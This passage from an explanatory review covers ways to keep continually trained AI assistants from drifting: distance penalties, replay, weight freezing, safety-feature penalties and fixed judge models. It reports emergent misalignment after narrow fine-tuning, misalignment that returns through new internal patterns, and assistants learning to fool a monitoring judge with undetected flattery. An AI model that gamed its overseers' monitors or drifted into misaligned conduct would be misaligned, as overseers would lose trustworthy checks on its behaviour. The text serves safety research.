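The method worked less well against insecure code. Tagade and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model 100 times who it was. After training on unpopular tastes, GPT-4.1 gave varied and often false answers, but after training on insecure code it usually still identified itself correctly. They suggest that reports help mainly when fine-tuning has disrupted the model's identity. An assistant that slowly becomes as careless as its users might still identify itself correctly, so the method might help less in that case. The comparison with other defenses also covered only GPT-4.1.

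Training on self-reports can also pass on bad behavior. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a misaligned version, it became about as misaligned as that version. A developer who collected new reports from the assistant every night could therefore spread the drift that the reports were meant to prevent. Using only reports from the original model avoids this risk, which is another reason to prefer a fixed reference.

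### Protecting the original model's faults

All these methods depend on a judgment about what is worth keeping. Kaczér and colleagues say they presume the original model to be aligned. If it isn't, a distance penalty preserves its faults along with its good conduct. The unfiltered model that Tice and colleagues trained still made misaligned choices 34% of the time after post-training, and a KL penalty that worked perfectly would have kept it at that rate.

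Penalties can also block moral learning that people would want. Riché and colleagues tested a KL penalty on neutral text in nine experiments, each with one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one experiment, the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, the penalty gave the worst trade-off between the two traits of all the methods compared, even when the researchers chose its best strength for each experiment. The averages are uncertain, but the problem follows from the formula, which measures only the size of a change, so the penalty limits how far any change spreads, whether good or bad.

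In the kidney experiment, for example, a strong penalty would have preserved the original models' weaker preference for lighter drinkers, although no one had decided that this preference was right. Replay gives developers more freedom because they can choose text that expresses better views than the original model's. But if the original assistant advised everyone to read every privacy notice in full, and the replayed text did the same, the assistant would keep giving that advice, even to someone who had five minutes to book an ambulance.

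## Freezing part of the system

Replay and distance penalties leave every weight open to change and try to limit the damage. A developer can instead keep training away from part of the system altogether. For the privacy assistant, there are three main ways to do this:

- Freeze some of the weights inside the model and train only the rest.
- Train a separate model to predict what users will do, so that its training can't alter the model that gives advice.
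- Let the assistant keep learning, but have a judge with fixed weights review what it proposes to do.

### Shielding a robot's language model

The most developed form of partial freezing comes from robotics. A robot built on a vision-language model often has an extra module that turns the model's internal activity into smooth movements. The module starts with random weights, so its early gradients carry little useful information. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that these gradients damage what the vision-language model has already learned. When told to put a spoon in a bin, one of their robots picked up a piece of trash instead.

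Their method, Knowledge Insulation, has three parts. The movement module reads the language model's activity, but the training program stops the module's gradients before they reach the language model. The language model separately learns to predict the same movements as a sequence of tokens, so that its activity comes to contain what the module needs. It also keeps training on captions and questions about images, which is a kind of replay. The loss is

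L = −log p(text and movement tokens) + α·‖movement error‖²

where α sets the weight of the second term. Because of the gradient stop, the first term trains only the language model and the second only the movement module.

Driess and colleagues tried the simpler approach of freezing the language model completely and training only the module. The robot scored 0% in tests that included folding shirts and putting household items in a drawer. Their explanation is that vision-language models learn nothing about robot control in pretraining, so the models' activity doesn't contain enough information to guide an arm.

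Knowledge Insulation did better than all the alternatives on the drawer task, in rooms the robot had never seen. Without the gradient stop, the robot followed instructions less reliably. But on the table-clearing task, a version without the stop also followed instructions well if it had trained on the image-and-text data, so replaying that data may account for some of the benefit. On a public set of tabletop tasks, the method scored 0.55 and an earlier model 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

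In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) retested the idea and compared it with one of their own. They ran a frozen copy of the original vision-language model alongside the model in training. At every layer, they penalized the trained model more the further its activity moved from the copy's, which they call anchoring. They also trained the model to name the direction of each movement, such as "left".

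The table shows success rates on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO changes the wording of instructions, the objects or their positions, and LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting and camera angle.

| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Language model fully frozen | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Knowledge Insulation with replay | 48.5% | 72.4% |
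| Anchoring alone | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Anchoring and direction labels | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Knowledge Insulation did worse here than ordinary fine-tuning. But Dalal and colleagues wrote their own version of it for a language model with only half a billion weights, so the result may be weak evidence about the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed 94% of the models' ability to answer questions about images within 10,000 steps, while the full method preserved about 65% of it. The fully frozen model kept all of it but had the lowest success rates.

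Both studies measured knowledge and skills, and neither tested a moral disposition, such as whether a robot would refuse to hurt someone. There is some reason to doubt that anchoring would protect such a disposition, because it closely resembles LDIFS, the penalty on internal activity that did almost nothing to prevent emergent misalignment.

Knowledge Insulation blocks gradients from an untrained module, but the language model still learns to predict the recorded actions. If the privacy assistant were built this way, its language model would still learn from dismissed notices. Freezing the language model completely would prevent that, and it might work better for clicks than for robot arms, because base models already predict many human choices well.

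### Frozen weights and changed behavior

Low-rank adapters also leave the original weights frozen and sit on top of them. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) argues that such methods therefore inherently preserve a model's safety. Its evidence is that a small Qwen model scored 0% on a set of arithmetic problems after full fine-tuning. That is a severe loss of skill, but it doesn't show what happens to moral conduct.

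Experiments on emergent misalignment contradict the argument. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama assistant on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated requests rose from 0% to 40%, even though the original weights did not change. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also tests narrowly misaligned adapters loaded on top of a base model.

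In the two-weight example, freezing w and training only v would keep the advice at 1 while v fell to −1. But this would work only because v has no effect on advice. If the advice were w + 0.6v, it would fall to 0.4 even with w frozen. An adapter normally contributes to every output, so its effect on advice is rarely zero.

The developer can at least recover the original model exactly by removing the adapter. But a saved copy of the original weights would also allow this, and either way the assistant loses everything it has learned about its users.

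### Do values have a place of their own?

Freezing would be more useful if moral dispositions were located in a part of the model that developers could find. Most research on locating them concerns one narrow disposition, the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Some evidence suggests that alignment and new tasks depend on partly different layers. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) places the changes most important to alignment in layers 25 to 30 of a 30-layer model, and those that serve the new task mainly in layers 12 to 20. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, a probe could still recognise harmful requests with 98% accuracy, but the layers that had encoded the decision to refuse or comply were disrupted. Freezing only the parts that recognise harm would therefore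 not preserve the decision to refuse.

According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), freezing safety-critical weights maintains a model's basic safety but limits how far it can adapt. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that freezing layers linked to refusal helped when the training data contained a few harmful examples, but not when it contained a hundred.

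Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions in the weights that affects safety and nothing else. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions and took the main directions of the difference as candidates. They then fine-tuned the post-trained models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and measured how much of each change in the weights lay along those directions:

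E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Δ is the whole change, and PΔ is the part along the chosen directions. If a model had only two weights, and the first changed by 3 and the second by 4, Δ would have a squared length of 25. If the chosen direction were the first weight, PΔ would have a squared length of 9, so E would be 9/25, or 36%.

About the same share of the change lay along these directions in harmful training as in mathematics training, which suggests that the directions aren't specific to safety. They did have unusually strong effects, but on mathematics as well as on harmfulness. When the researchers kept only the part of each change that lay along the directions, mathematics training improved mathematics more, and harmful training did more harm, than equally large changes along random directions.

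Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along these directions. As the models became less harmful, they also became worse at mathematics. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. They tested only linear directions, in models with at most 7 billion weights, so safety might still be separable in a more complicated way. A layer could also be especially important for refusal, as *AlignGuard-LoRA* proposes, and still serve other functions.

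Ustaomeroglu and Qu had more success with a narrower target. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 patterns of activity at layer 20 of their Llama model that controlled misalignment in both directions. Pushing one of these patterns towards misalignment made the original model behave worse, and pushing it back improved a misaligned model. For patterns that become more active with misalignment, they added this penalty to the loss:

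λ·Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a pattern's activity in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 0.2, a rise in z to 0.7 adds 0.25λ to the loss, while a fall below 0.2 adds nothing. For patterns that weaken as the model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to a fall instead.

The researchers also froze the layers after the 20th, because training could otherwise change them in ways that bypassed the penalty. This cut misaligned answers from 38% to 3%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. Without the freezing, a penalty strong enough to reduce misalignment by a similar amount made 12% of answers incoherent. The same 20 patterns also reduced misalignment when the training data were about health, law, careers, education, cars or computer code.

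But misalignment gradually returned as training continued, even with the later layers frozen. A new search found other patterns at layer 20 that could also control misalignment, and blocking both the original and new patterns kept it lower. Training had evidently produced the same behavior through different patterns, much as it did when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the gradient. This gradual return matters more than the initial success for an assistant that trains every night indefinitely.

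### Predicting one thing and advising another

Suppose a separate predictor trains on the click log and predicts a 99.78% chance that a user will dismiss the next privacy notice. The adviser is another model, which never trains on the log. It receives this forecast and still recommends reading the notice.

A developer could build this pair without storing two full models, by adding one adapter to a single set of original weights. The developer would train the adapter on the log, and the system would switch it on for forecasts and off for advice. With the adapter off, the adviser would be exactly the original model. Freezing the weights does protect behavior in this arrangement, because no parameters trained on the log affect the advice.

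For the two to stay apart, several things must hold:

- No gradient from the click log reaches the weights that produce advice.
- The adviser receives the forecast as a statement about the user, not as a draft of its own answer.
- Nobody rewards the adviser for matching what users do or for making the forecast come true.
- Conversations shaped by forecasts don't later become training data for the adviser.

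The second condition is easy to violate in a language model. Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), points out that when people predict what someone else will say, they predict sounds they will hear, whereas speaking requires commands to the larynx. A language model doesn't separate the two, because its prediction of the next word becomes its output as soon as the system prints it. A forecast that "the user will click dismiss" therefore differs from a decision to click dismiss only in how the rest of the system uses it.

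The closest design that researchers have tested is a robot controller. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, noticed that each robot demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so a single model can learn to rely on the images and ignore the instruction. They split the job between two models. One proposes likely actions from the image, and the other scores how well each action fits the instruction:

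p(action | image, instruction) ∝ p(action | image) · L(instruction | image, action)

This controller handled new instructions, objects and surroundings better than the existing methods tested alongside it. The tests covered only robot tasks and did not measure moral dispositions.

The same formula would work poorly for combining a forecast of human behavior with a moral judgment. Suppose the assistant has to act for a user, and the predictor assigns a probability of 0.0022 to opening the policy and 0.9978 to dismissing the notice. A second model, with sound values, scores opening at 0.9 and dismissing at 0.1. The products are about 0.002 and 0.1, so the system opens the policy only 2% of the time. The models have separate weights and the values are intact, but people's habits still determine the action. A robot avoids this problem because its first model proposes what the arm can do, whereas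 a person's habits don't limit what the assistant can do.

Forecasts can also affect advice through ordinary reasoning. Suppose the adviser compares the expected benefit of a recommendation with the annoyance it causes:

value = p·b − c

where p is the chance that the user follows the advice, b is the benefit if they do, and c is the annoyance. With p at 0.0022, b at 10 and c at 0.05, the value is about −0.03, so the adviser says nothing about the notice. It cares as much about privacy as before, and a test that left out the forecast would find its advice unchanged. Developers therefore need to test the adviser with forecasts in its prompt.

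Staying silent is sometimes right, since advice that nobody follows does little good. But offering a two-sentence summary can be better. By the same calculation, the offer is worth 2.35 if 30% of users would read the summary with a benefit of 8. An adviser that considers only the options in the click log, opening or dismissing the notice, will miss the summary.

### A judge with fixed weights

A developer who wants the assistant itself to keep learning could have a fixed model review its proposed answers and actions, as HazardArena's checking model did for a robot arm. The fixed model never trains on the click log, so its standards don't change.

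The main objection, made by Byrnes, is that strong training would teach the assistant to fool the judge. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as training rewards something the judge fails to detect. Suppose 0.2% of the assistant's answers contain a kind of flattery that the judge doesn't detect and therefore approves, and users' ratings double the odds of such answers every night. They will make up about 6% of answers after five nights and 67% after ten.

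Keeping the judge's scores away from the learner helps. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that sees and learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past the monitor, and says it is unclear how hard it would be to keep the scores from the agent. Even hidden scores can affect what the assistant learns. If the judge blocks bad answers and the assistant later trains on the remaining conversations, it learns from examples the judge has selected, including the judge's mistakes.

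One reply is that light optimisation may not reach those mistakes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In its experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The experiment involved no judge, so it supports the reply only by analogy. The effects of light training also accumulate. If the odds of undetected flattery grew by 10% a night instead of doubling, flattery would reach 67% of answers in about 73 nights instead of ten.

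Light optimisation therefore needs periodic checks. In the faster case, a person who read 100 answers after five nights would have a 99.8% chance of seeing the flattery at least once. People or a different model have to do the checks, because the judge would miss the same answers again. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that testing saved versions at regular intervals would take a lot of resources.

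Automatic checks would require fewer resources. *STABLE* (2025) uses three measures, including KL divergence, to limit how far a LoRA adapter can drift during continual updates. Like distance penalties, this limit would have to cover requests for advice as well as click forecasts.

A frozen judge may also limit improvement. In the toy simulation in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a frozen judge avoided one kind of drift, but answer quality ended up almost the same as with a judge that kept changing. Quality was far higher when the simulation continually corrected the judge against the true standard, which developers don't have for moral questions.

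Finally, a fixed judge keeps its moral mistakes. If it is a copy of the original assistant, it will approve whatever that assistant got wrong. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that some revision of an AI's values is desirable, such as extending moral concern to animals. A judge that counted only harm to people would keep approving advice on the cheapest way to cage hens, and might mark the assistant down as unhelpful for objecting. The essay also warns that reflection can lead to atrocious conclusions, such as killing people to end all suffering.

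Developers can replace the judge, but someone has to decide that the new one is better. That decision can't be based on the assistant's changed views, because they may be the drift the judge was meant to catch.
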